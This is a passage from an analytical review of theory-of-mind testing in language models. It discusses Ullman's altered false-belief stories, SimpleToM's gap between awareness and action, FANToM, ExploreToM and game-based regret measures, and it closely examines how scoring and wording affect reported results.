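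The weight a failure deserves therefore depends on how often someone who tracks beliefs would make the same mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model relying on the familiar pattern gets an altered story wrong 80% of the time, and a model that tracks beliefs gets it wrong 1% of the time. A single wrong answer then divides the odds that the model tracks beliefs by 80. With the earlier figures for passing a familiar story (95% for a model that tracks beliefs, 80% for one that doesn't), each independent pass multiplies those odds by only 1.19, so it takes about 26 passes to offset the failure. Ullman would then be right to give a failure far more weight than a pass. But if models that track beliefs got the altered story wrong 40% of the time, the failure would only halve the odds, and about four passes would offset it.

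Ullman's argument is therefore strongest for alterations that people find easy. Repeated failures add to the evidence only if they have different causes. For example, a model that gets 15 stories about glass wrong may be making the same mistake about glass in all of them.

### Finding the step that failed

A model's wrong answer doesn't show which step of its reasoning failed. If we rewrite the altered story to supply one of the steps, and the model then answers correctly, that step was probably the difficulty. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) did this with the transparent-container version of unexpected contents. In one of its 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which she loves, ice cream or jam.

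To answer "ice cream", a reader must realise that people can see into the container, that Anna looks at it when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees. Pi and colleagues made these steps explicit one at a time. They ran each version 20 times at a temperature of 1, and swapped the two foods in case one went more naturally with the container. In a longer version of the study, published in 2025, they added the last two rows of this table, which they tested only on GPT-4.

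| What the story adds or changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
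| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Stating explicitly that people could see inside the container made no difference. Mentioning that Anna looked at it helped somewhat, though both models still did worse than guessing. The large improvement came when the story stated that she recognised the contents. GPT-4 then reached 90%, similar to the score Kosinski reported for the original stories.

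The word "recognises" might have been a hint, because it refers to Anna's state of mind. The extra sentence also puts more text between the label and the question, which could make "jam" less likely. The last two rows test these explanations. Adding a sentence of the same length about recognising the words on the label raised GPT-4's score only to 27%. Visualising the contents raised it to 56%, about half of the improvement from recognising the contents. The wording therefore probably explains some but not all of the effect.

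These results are evidence against the idea that GPT-4 gives a memorised answer to any story about a mislabelled container, since the extra sentence left the container mislabelled. But they don't rule out a failure in ToM. In the 2024 version of the study, Pi and colleagues suggested that the failures might come from a lack of general common sense rather than an inability to represent mental states. In the 2025 version, they say that inferring recognition from looking is arguably a crucial part of ToM. This seems right, because a theory of mind would be of little use if it didn't connect what people see with what they know. A story that states that Anna recognises the ice cream gives the model much of the inference the test was meant to measure.

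Keller and Eisenmann interpret the study more favourably to the models. They argue that language models have never seen a transparent bag, so they find it harder to infer that somebody can see what is in it, and that many of the errors come from gaps like this in their knowledge of the world. But GPT-4 did no better when the story stated that anyone could see inside. It needed help with the step from looking to recognising, which depends at least as much on understanding minds as on knowing about transparent materials.

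### Separating minds from glass and wording

Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people and models failed because they stuck to the familiar script or because they overlooked physical facts such as transparency. A tester can find out by asking about each step separately, as these questions do for the transparent bag of popcorn.

| Question | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|
| A camera photographs the bag. What does the picture show inside it? | The model has not used the fact that the bag is transparent |
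| Sam looks at the bag. What can she see inside it? | It has not applied that fact to a person |
| Does Sam know what is in the bag? | It has not gone from seeing to knowing |
| What will Sam tell her friend is in the bag? | It has not used her knowledge to predict what she does |

The camera serves the same purpose as the photograph in Zaitchik's test for children. Each question needs a new conversation, because a correct answer to the first would be a hint for the others. If a model gets the first two right and the third wrong, misunderstanding the plastic doesn't explain its error.

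A simpler solution is to alter the stories without adding new physical facts. The questions about Mark, who moved the cat himself, and Natalie, who never left the room, test belief tracking better than stories with glass chests do. Hu and colleagues, however, expect tests to become more complicated. As models improve, testers will need harder stories to find failures, and these tend to be longer, with more characters and less familiar objects. Similar demands have misled psychologists about children, some of whom show signs of understanding beliefs at a younger age when the task is simpler.

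The wording of a story also needs checking, because it can hint at an answer. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent-bag story which mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. Somebody watching the scene would learn nothing from this, but a reader may wonder why the writer mentioned it and conclude that Sam has only the label to go on. Ullman's own stories have a similar problem. He kept the sentence in which John doesn't know what happened while he was away, even in the version where Mark has phoned to tell him about the move. A reader could reasonably take that sentence as a sign that John is mistaken.

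To check for this, the tester can remove the sentence and see whether the answer changes. The tester can also make an equally small change that should not affect the answer, such as making the bag green. If that changes the answer too, the model is sensitive to small changes in general, as GPT-3.5 was to a double space, and the result is weak evidence of how it handles beliefs. The tester should also give every version to people and drop or rewrite any that most people get wrong.

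### Newer models

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now do well on most of Ullman's alterations. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of his eight changes, because newer models might have learned the published stories. In several of the new stories, Jake finds a shoe box that holds toys but is labelled "nike shoes". De Haan and colleagues asked two questions about each story and gave full marks only if both the answer and the explanation were right. They report results for seven of the eight changes, leaving out the one about the person who moved the object. The table shows the share of the available marks that each model earned.

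| Model | Misleading labels and signs, or someone tells the character the truth (five stories) | Moved object in plain view (two stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 25% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 70% | 0% |

Reasoning seems to have helped Claude. Without it, Claude said Jake would believe his own false label, which would "override his memory" of putting toys in the box. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself. Exposure to Ullman's examples during training may have raised both of Claude's results, but it can't easily explain the difference between them.

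Some of the remaining errors came from how the questions were worded. In one, the model had to judge whether a statement was true or false: that Jake, a shoe enthusiast, was delighted to find the box. A friend had already told Jake that the box held toys. DeepSeek R1 worked out that Jake knew this and shouldn't be delighted, but then mistook the statement for part of the story and answered "true".

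The two stories that nearly every model failed are about a flower. In one, Adu leaves it in a transparent bag of water, and Lin moves it to an aquarium while Adu is out. In the other, the flower is on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues think these stories are hard because the reader has to picture the room. Yet the models did well when Jake's shoe box was see-through, so transparency alone can't explain the failures. One difference is that the reader is told you can see inside the shoe box, but has to work out that the flower is visible.

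The flower stories also never mention that Adu looks around, so a reader could fairly answer that, as he comes through the door, he still thinks the flower is where he left it. But the published summary of Claude's reasoning about the suitcase does not mention that Adu might see the flower. It describes the story as a classic false-belief task and gives the usual answer. With one story for each change and no results from people, it is hard to know how much of this failure is due to Claude.

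De Haan and colleagues conclude that models already had most of the necessary ability in 2023, and that reasoning helps them use it more reliably. They suggest testing this by giving a model without reasoning training several attempts at each question and counting the question as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. On a question with two possible answers, five random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time, so the test would work only if the model also had to give a correct explanation.

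Other recent work is less encouraging. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested did much worse on altered false-belief stories than on standard ones. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their accuracy overall but lowered it on some kinds of alteration. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the ToM performance of leading models as brittle. However, the newest model that de Haan and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the failures they found may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

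Some evidence also suggests that reasoning can make a model too ready to assume that characters are mistaken. De Haan and colleagues reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a reworded version of ToMi, the collection of template stories. Testers can choose how much two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o1, reason. GPT-4o was not trained as a reasoning model.

| Model | False-belief questions right | True-belief questions right | Average |
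|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning made o1 better at telling the two kinds of story apart. It did not do this for o3-mini, which became more likely to treat characters as mistaken while its average score stayed at about 64%. Its score on false-belief stories rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, so testing it only on those stories would have made it look as if more reasoning had given it a near-perfect understanding of other people's beliefs.

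## Everyday scenes and conversations

Most of the stories about Sally, Maxi and Sam spell out who saw what, which we usually have to work out for ourselves in daily life. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could do so, using 1,147 two-sentence stories set in places such as supermarkets, hospitals and offices. The March 2026 revision reports results for 21 models. When asked directly, the leading models nearly always correctly said whether a character knew something, but many of them then predicted that the same character would act on information the character didn't have.

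### Three questions about a can of Pringles

In one SimpleToM story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps in it in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention that nobody can see into the can, or that Mary hasn't noticed the mould. BigToM's stories include sentences of that kind, which a model might use as keywords. Each SimpleToM story comes with three questions.

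| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? | No | Yes |
| What will Mary do next? | Pay for the crisps | Report the mould |
| Mary paid and did not report the mould. How would you describe her behaviour? | Reasonable | Not reasonable |

The awareness question tests explicit ToM, the ability to say what someone knows or believes. The behaviour and judgment questions test applied ToM, the ability to use that understanding to predict or judge what the person does.

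The stories cover ten kinds of setting, each with its own reason for the character to be unaware. Shoppers can't inspect packaged food, buyers of second-hand goods can't see hidden faults, and colleagues can't look into a locked phone or under someone's shirt. Four language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 32% that three crowdworkers all accepted. The workers had to agree that the character was unlikely to notice the hidden fact, and that one of the two possible actions fitted someone unaware of it and the other fitted someone aware of it.

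These are the results for seven of the models. Guessing would give 50% on every question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

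GPT-5 got the awareness question right in 98.5% of stories and the behaviour question right in 64.4%. So in at least 34% of stories, it answered that the character was unaware of the hidden fact and then chose an action that makes sense only for someone who knows it. With 1,147 stories, the margin of error on each figure is at most about 3 percentage points.

The last four models in the table reason before they answer, and as a group they did better on judgment. But more reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 84.1% on behaviour, while the later o1 scored 58.8%, or 60.2% at high effort.

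Scores also varied widely between settings, much as they did across Tong and colleagues' 46 kinds of task. Models predicted behaviour best in stories about healthcare products. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert to medical topics. Another possible explanation is that these stories can involve deception. In one, a sports therapist knows that a cream contains a banned substance but praises it to an athlete to earn a commission. A story about someone concealing a fact draws attention to the person who doesn't know it, whereas the Pringles story has no deceiver.

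GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B did badly on judgment overall, but less badly on stories about closed or misleadingly labelled containers. These stories are the most like the Smarties task, so familiarity may have helped.

### Why judgment scores fall below chance

A model that didn't understand the judgment question would score about 50%. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10.0%, so it called the behaviour unreasonable in nine stories out of ten. The simplest explanation is that it judged Mary's purchase by the mould instead of by what she knew.

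Errors on the behaviour question can arise in the same way. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same wrong answer when prompted to reason step by step. Its reasoning began with the snake and concluded that the neighbour would be worried about safety, without addressing whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

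The word "reasonable" is also a problem because it has two ordinary meanings. Buying the crisps was reasonable given what Mary knew, but it was not a good thing to do, because they were mouldy. Gu and colleagues tried several other wordings, such as asking whether it was "wrong" of Mary to pay, or offering "irresponsible" as an answer. The three models they tested never scored above 30%, and the researchers concluded that the wording did not explain the low scores.

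I don't think this rules out the wording as an explanation. All the alternative questions they print leave open whether to judge Mary by what she knew or by the facts, and all keep the contrast between what she did and what she did not do. Saying that Mary chose to pay "and not" to report the mould could suggest to a reader that she knew about it, because she could have chosen to report it only if she did. A better check would drop the contrast and ask whether paying was reasonable given what Mary knew at the time.

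Some answers scored as correct are also debatable. In one story, William has an infected spider bite under his clothes, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament, expecting him to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the coworker's expectation unreasonable, partly because people may have many reasons to decline. That is a fair point about manners, whether or not the coworker knew about the bite.

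People seem to cope with the ambiguity better than models do. Gu and colleagues asked crowdworkers 150 questions about 50 of the stories and collected one answer to each. People's accuracy stayed high on all three kinds of question and fell much less than the models' did. With only 50 questions of each kind, the human scores could be off by 8 points or more, but that is small compared with GPT-5's drop from 98.5% to 40.0%. So most people take "reasonable" in the intended sense, unlike most of the models. The difference is real, even if part of it has more to do with the meaning of a word than with understanding minds.

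### The same answer every time

SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. The character never knows the hidden fact, so the right answers to the three questions are always "no", the action of an unaware person, and "reasonable". A model that treated every character as unaware would score 100%.

Gu and colleagues defend using only false beliefs by arguing that a true-belief story can't show whether a model is following the character's belief or the facts, but a matched pair of stories can. In a second version of the Pringles story, a shop assistant could tell Mary about the mould before she reaches the till. Mary should then report it, and paying without mentioning it would no longer be reasonable.

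*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models with "typed decision models", which assign probabilities to a list of options instead of writing text. One of these, OpenJev-0.6B, which is tiny by current standards, answered only 3.7% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly. Yet it scored 83.5% on behaviour and judgment combined, the highest of the twelve models in the study. It can't have reached that score by applying its answers about awareness, because nearly all of them were wrong. A high applied score on SimpleToM is therefore weak evidence of applied ToM. The larger models' low scores are harder to dismiss, because a tendency to assume that characters are unaware would have raised them.

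### What reminders and step-by-step prompts change

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three of the models. In one, they reminded the model of the awareness question and its own answer before asking the next question. They also asked the models to think step by step, with or without an instruction to consider what each person is aware of. Each cell gives the behaviour score, then the judgment score.

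| Help given | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5%, 15.3% | 58.2%, 10.0% | 67.0%, 24.9% |
| Step by step | 62.8%, 39.2% | 57.2%, 35.2% | 77.2%, 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8%, 42.2% | 89.5%, 25.8% | 96.9%, 84.1% |
| Step by step, considering awareness | 87.4%, 86.7% | 87.5%, 79.9% | 92.7%, 77.8% |
| Reminder, and step by step considering awareness | 93.5%, 94.7% | 94.9%, 90.7% | 96.9%, 96.5% |

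A general request to reason helped only somewhat, as the snake story suggests it would. Telling the models to consider a character's awareness helped far more. This instruction may have improved judgment scores partly by clarifying which sense of "reasonable" was meant. GPT-4o's judgment score rose from 15.3% to 86.7%, which is about what we would expect if it had understood the situation all along but had been answering a different question.

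Chung and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the reminder, using 200 of SimpleToM's behaviour questions and a typed decision model called Jev. Jev scored 65.0% with no help. Adding the awareness question without an answer raised its score to 80.5%, and including Jev's own answer raised it to 88.5%. So about two-thirds of the improvement (15.5 of 23.5 points) came from mentioning awareness. When the reminder included the opposite of Jev's answer, Jev still scored 75.5%, better than with no reminder, even though the opposite answer was usually wrong.

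They then tested a reminder that read "no" for every story, whatever Jev had answered. Jev made the same 200 choices as when the reminder contained its own answers. So in SimpleToM, a reminder can work without any inference about the particular character.

### What an average hides

Many ToM tests report a single score. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, show how misleading this can be with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It averaged 51.5% on SimpleToM, which looks like guessing. But the average came from three very different scores:

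(99.4 + 28.9 + 26.2) / 3 = 154.5 / 3 = 51.5

Llama answered 99.4% of awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of behaviour questions and 26.2% of judgment questions. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B averaged 57.6%, with 100.0% on awareness, 69.6% on behaviour and 3.1% on judgment. The average also depends on the designers' decision to give SimpleToM two applied questions for each explicit one. If explicit and applied ToM counted equally, Llama would score 63.5% with the same answers.

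Saxena and colleagues also tried to close the gap. A reminder raised Llama's behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%, but raised its judgment score only from 26.2% to 34.0%. Showing the model an answered question about the same kind of situation raised behaviour to 66.0% but lowered judgment to 14.0%. They also gave the model a very small amount of training before each question, adjusting a few added parameters on an answered example. That raised behaviour to 37.1% without a reminder and 69.7% with one, so most of the improvement came from the reminder.

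### Missing ability or unused ability

The gap may exist because Llama lacks some of the reasoning that leads from "Mary doesn't know about the mould" to "Mary will pay", or because it can do that reasoning but doesn't unless prompted. The improvement from 28.9% to 63.2% seems to favour the second explanation, because a reminder doesn't teach the model anything about shoppers.

However, the reminder does part of the task for the model. To predict what Mary will do, a reader has to realise that her knowledge matters, work out what she knows, and infer how she will act. The reminder supplies the first two steps, so the model's success with it shows only that the model can often manage the third. The altered stories that Pi and colleagues gave GPT-4 had the same problem when they stated that Anna recognised the ice cream. Realising without a hint that another person's knowledge matters is arguably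 a large part of ToM.

A model shown examples with answers might learn to choose whichever option doesn't mention the hidden fact, because in SimpleToM the correct prediction is always what someone unaware of that fact would do. Saxena and colleagues also tried examples from other kinds of setting, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the shortcut.

A failure to recover also doesn't show that an ability is missing, since a different prompt might have worked. In Gu and colleagues' study, the larger Llama model scored only 25.8% on judgment with a reminder, which could have been mistaken for a lack of ability. It scored 90.7% when the instruction to consider awareness was added.

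The choice between the two readings may matter little to someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot. A person asking for advice about a colleague won't first ask the chatbot what the colleague knows, so the score without help is the better guide to what they will get. Developers can see from the score with help that a change to the instructions might be enough.

### One model, three sets of scores

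Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama-3.1-8B, with quite different results. The same is true of the small model Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Model and study | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% |

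Chung and colleagues tested Llama on 891 of SimpleToM's questions and got a third set of scores, with 82.5% on awareness and 56.7% on behaviour and judgment combined. The combined score was about 47% for Gu and colleagues and 28% for Saxena and colleagues.

Differences in scoring could produce gaps of this size. Gu and colleagues had the model reply with the letter of an option. Saxena and colleagues instead calculated the probability the model assigned to the words of each option, and counted the more probable option as its answer. This second method is affected by how predictable the wording is. If a model gives "Reasonable" a probability of 10%, "Not" 15%, and "reasonable" 90% after "Not", then "Not reasonable" wins with 13.5% (0.15 × 0.90), even if the model would have picked the letter for "Reasonable". An option like "report the moldy chips" is also easier to predict than one with new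 words, because it repeats words from the story. The size of these effects varies between models, so changing the method can raise one model's score and lower another's.

Having models reply with a letter also has a weakness, because many models prefer particular letters. If the options appear equally often in either order, a model that always picks the same letter scores 50%. In Gu and colleagues' results, three other small models scored between 49% and 50% on judgment, while most of the larger ones scored far below that. The small models may have been answering without regard to the content, and probably didn't understand Mary better than the larger ones did.

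Llama-3.1-8B's answers support this. Gu and colleagues report that it got behaviour right and judgment wrong in 17% of stories. Since it got behaviour right in 38.5%, it got both right in about 21.5%. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 21.0%, which is 38.5% multiplied by its judgment score of 54.6%. Whether Llama correctly predicted what Mary would do therefore had almost no bearing on whether it correctly judged what she did. In the later study, its judgment score fell to 26.2%, closer to those of the larger models. This may be because comparing the words of the options removes any preference for a letter.

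The prompts and the way the researchers ran the model also differed, so scoring may not account for the whole difference. Scoring the same model both ways on identical prompts would show how much it does. For now, the finding that models do worse on applied questions than on awareness is much better supported than any estimate of the gap's size.

### Longer stories and changing minds

OpenToM, from 2024, has longer stories than tests that use two sentences and a single hidden fact, and its characters have personalities and preferences. In one story, Diego dislikes scarves and Amir likes them. Diego moves a scarf from a basket into a donation bin while Amir watches. Models are asked, in separate questions, how Amir feels about this and how full he thinks the basket is afterwards.

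Saxena and colleagues used the question about feelings as the explicit one and the question about the basket as the applied one. The gap almost disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.1% on explicit questions and 40.9% on applied ones, and GPT-oss-20B scored 35.1% and 35.9%. We can learn little from this about the gap in SimpleToM. Working out that a basket is emptier is different from predicting what somebody will do, and explicit and applied questions can have different numbers of options, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

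OpenToM is still hard for newer models. In Chung and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models of 2026, scored 57.6%, while a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 61.8%. Both had to choose an answer with little or no reasoning.

DynToM, a test from 2025, measures how well models track two characters' changing mental states over five scenes. In one example, Henry, a hotel's business analyst, suspects some guests of wrongdoing, then learns that they were on a scavenger hunt. Later he hears about thefts by staff and catches an employee altering the inventory. A model may have to say what Henry believed in the first scene, or how his belief changed over all five. The leading models of the time scored 44.7% below people on average, according to the DynToM paper.

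Saxena and colleagues gave their three models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene, which should have made questions about change much easier. Qwen-2.5-7B still scored only 42.2% overall, Llama-3.1-8B 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%, where guessing would give about 14%. Because the table supplied the characters' mental states, difficulty in inferring them can't explain most of the errors. The scoring may be partly responsible, since it disadvantages long options, and a description of how a belief changed over five scenes can be long.

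### Conversations that people join and leave

FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model can track who was present when somebody said something. For example, three friends might be planning a trip when Linda leaves to take a call. The others move the trip from April to May, and Linda comes back after they have changed the subject. The model should answer that the trip is in May and that Linda still thinks it is in April.

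FANToM tests this in several ways. The model may have to say what Linda believes, choose her belief from two options, list everyone who knows the new date, or answer yes or no about whether a particular person knows it. A model that tracks what Linda heard should get all of these right, so FANToM also reports how often a model answers the whole set correctly, a demanding standard like Kosinski's rule for solving a task. In 2023 the best models did far worse than people, even when they reasoned step by step.

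An October 2026 study by Chung and colleagues gives more recent scores, but for individual questions rather than whole sets. All the questions had two options. The factual questions are controls about what people said.

| Model | Who knows the information? | What does the person believe? | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.3% | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 35.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 21.6% | 95.5% |
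| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0% | 39.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 77.4% | 24.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-5.6-Luna answered 97.7% of the factual questions correctly, so it had clearly followed the conversations. It was also fairly good at saying who knew what, but when it had to choose what a person believed, it was wrong about three times in four. In FANToM, the wrong option is what somebody who had heard the whole conversation would believe. Choosing it is like agreeing that Linda missed the change of date and then saying she expected to travel in May. The model's errors on SimpleToM go in the same direction. It scored 87.2% there on awareness, but 31.0% on behaviour and judgment combined.

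The scores on questions about who knows what are less impressive than they look, because none of these models scored as high as Zhong and colleagues' name-matching shortcut did on the questions it covered.

The low scores on belief come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering. GPT-5.6-Luna ran at low effort, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran with its reasoning turned off, and the other three don't reason before answering. The scores therefore show what fast, cheap models do with a long conversation, which matters for products built on them. The best models of late 2026 might do much better with time to reason.

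In both SimpleToM and FANToM, the model's input includes the misleading information. *DialToM* (2026), a test based on real conversations between people, removes that information and gives the model only a description of the speakers' mental states, from which it has to predict how their conversation will continue. Models were again better at inferring mental states than at using them. Being misled by facts that a character doesn't know is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the gap, although predicting a conversation from a short description is hard for other reasons too.

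### Stories chosen because models fail them

Testers can also use a program to search for the stories that are hardest for a model. ExploreToM, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds stories out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody a secret. It updates each character's beliefs after every action, so it can always compute the right answer. It then searches for sequences of actions that a chosen model is likely to get wrong, and a language model can turn these into more natural prose. On some of the stories, GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 0%.

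These figures come from stories selected to be hard for the model, so they don't mean that GPT-4o gets 91% of all stories about beliefs wrong. If a model gets 90% of a program's stories right and the tester keeps only the failures, the model will score 0% on the stories that remain. The search is useful for finding weaknesses and producing training material, but a score on the selected stories depends on how hard the program searched and which model it searched against. A model that wasn't used in the selection should score higher on the same stories. That may be why Zhong and colleagues' small Qwen model scored 62% on ExploreToM before any special training, although small models may also have improved since 2024.

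Using a program to search for hard stories does not guarantee that solving them requires ToM, since Zhong and colleagues found a simple shortcut that works for most of ExploreToM. A tester who uses such a program should also report the model's results on a random sample of all the stories the program can generate, and check that simple rules fail on the stories it selects.

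## Coordination games with a partner

A model that answers questions about Mary and her mouldy crisps has no part in the story, but one that negotiates or works in a team has to choose its own actions in response to somebody else. Psychologists rarely test these abilities separately in people, because they assume that someone who can predict what another person will do will also use that prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that we can't assume this about language models, which can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. For this reason, they call most ToM benchmarks for these models "broken" and want tests in which the model takes part.

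### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal ToM, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional ToM, the ability to adapt to them. To measure literal ToM over *T* rounds of a game, they compare the partner's actions, *a*, with the model's predictions, *â*:

literal loss = D(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

The function φ can turn actions into something more abstract, such as the beliefs behind them, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. By this definition, SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do next tests literal ToM, even though it requires the model to apply information about her.

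They measure functional ToM by regret, the number of points the model could have earned but didn't:

regret = (*r*₁* − *r*₁) + … + (*r*_T* − *r*_T)

Here *r* is what the model earned in a round, and *r** is what the best strategy against this partner would have earned. The example below shows a single round of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who plays rock, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss.

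| The model plays | It earns | It could have earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rock | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 2 |

A model that picks its moves at random therefore has an average regret of 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds against a partner that made the same move every time. They also tested a simple program that started without knowing the payoffs and learned from the results of each round. The third column shows the regret a model would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

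| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 91.1% | 0.133 | 0.181 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama 2 predicted almost every move but played little better than at random. We can check the third column by hand. The reply to a wrong prediction either draws or loses, for an average regret of 1.5. Since 3.2% of the predictions were wrong, replying to every prediction would give an average regret of 3.2% of 1.5, or 0.048.

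The prompts differed between some of the models, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is clearly much smaller for Mistral Large 2 than for the older models. The gap is reversed for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which beat its partner in nearly every round but gave the wrong answer about a third of the time when asked what the partner would do. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling. A test of literal ToM can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how well a model will adapt.

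### What the regret measures

Llama 2 may have scored 96.8% with little understanding of its partner. The prompt listed all the earlier rounds, in which the partner had made the same move every time, and we would expect a program trained to continue text to repeat a word that has appeared dozens of times. When Riemer and colleagues gave Mixtral the same task as a question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When they asked it to think step by step, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing. So it may be wrong to say that these models know what the partner will do but fail to act on it.

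As on SimpleToM, a model may do badly because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use the ability unless prompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds a third possibility, that the model represents the information it needs but doesn't connect it to its choice of action. If the model only needed prompting, reminding it of its own prediction should close the gap between prediction and action. Reminders helped Mixtral only a little, lowering its regret from 0.881 to 0.643, when following its predictions would have lowered it to 0.119.

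Riemer and colleagues then told Llama 3 70B what the partner was about to play. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, which was still worse than the learning program's 0.083. The model no longer had to infer anything about its partner and only had to find the best reply in a table of payoffs. More than half of its original regret remained, so much of what the game measured was probably difficulty with payoffs and long prompts. Revealing the partner's move works as a control question, much like asking where the marble really is, so testers should report scores both with and without the move revealed.

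The learning program raises a different problem, because it did very well by recording which moves had worked, without any concept of belief or desire. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional ToM by the problem a system solves and not by how it solves it. That definition makes sense for someone who only wants a model that adapts. But the same program would do just as well against a machine that could only play rock, so low regret against a partner who always plays rock does not show whether a model tracks beliefs.

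Slightly less predictable partners were harder for the models. DeepSeek-R1's regret rose from 0.074 to 0.906, close to random play, when the partner always played the move that would have beaten DeepSeek-R1's previous one. It did much better in Battle of the Sexes, in which the players score only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. Its regret was 0.045 per round, out of a possible 10 points, when the partner copied its last move. However, a player facing someone who copies it can keep choosing its own favourite, so DeepSeek-R1 could achieve this result with hardly any adaptation.

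To spot games like this, Riemer and colleagues suggest taking the best strategy against one partner, using it against another chosen at random, and calculating the regret. In rock-paper-scissors with partners who never change their move, the regret is 1 per round, the same as for random play. If the regret is close to 0, one strategy works with every partner, so the game can't show whether a model adapts.

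Playing each move a third of the time is a poor strategy with the people and programs a model interacts with, because most are predictable in some respects and many are trying to cooperate. Some game theorists would still call it the right strategy, because no opponent can exploit it, and Riemer and colleagues agree that it is sensible against the strongest possible opponent. They also grant that literal ToM may be enough for a system that only informs a human decision.

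### Choosing the same word

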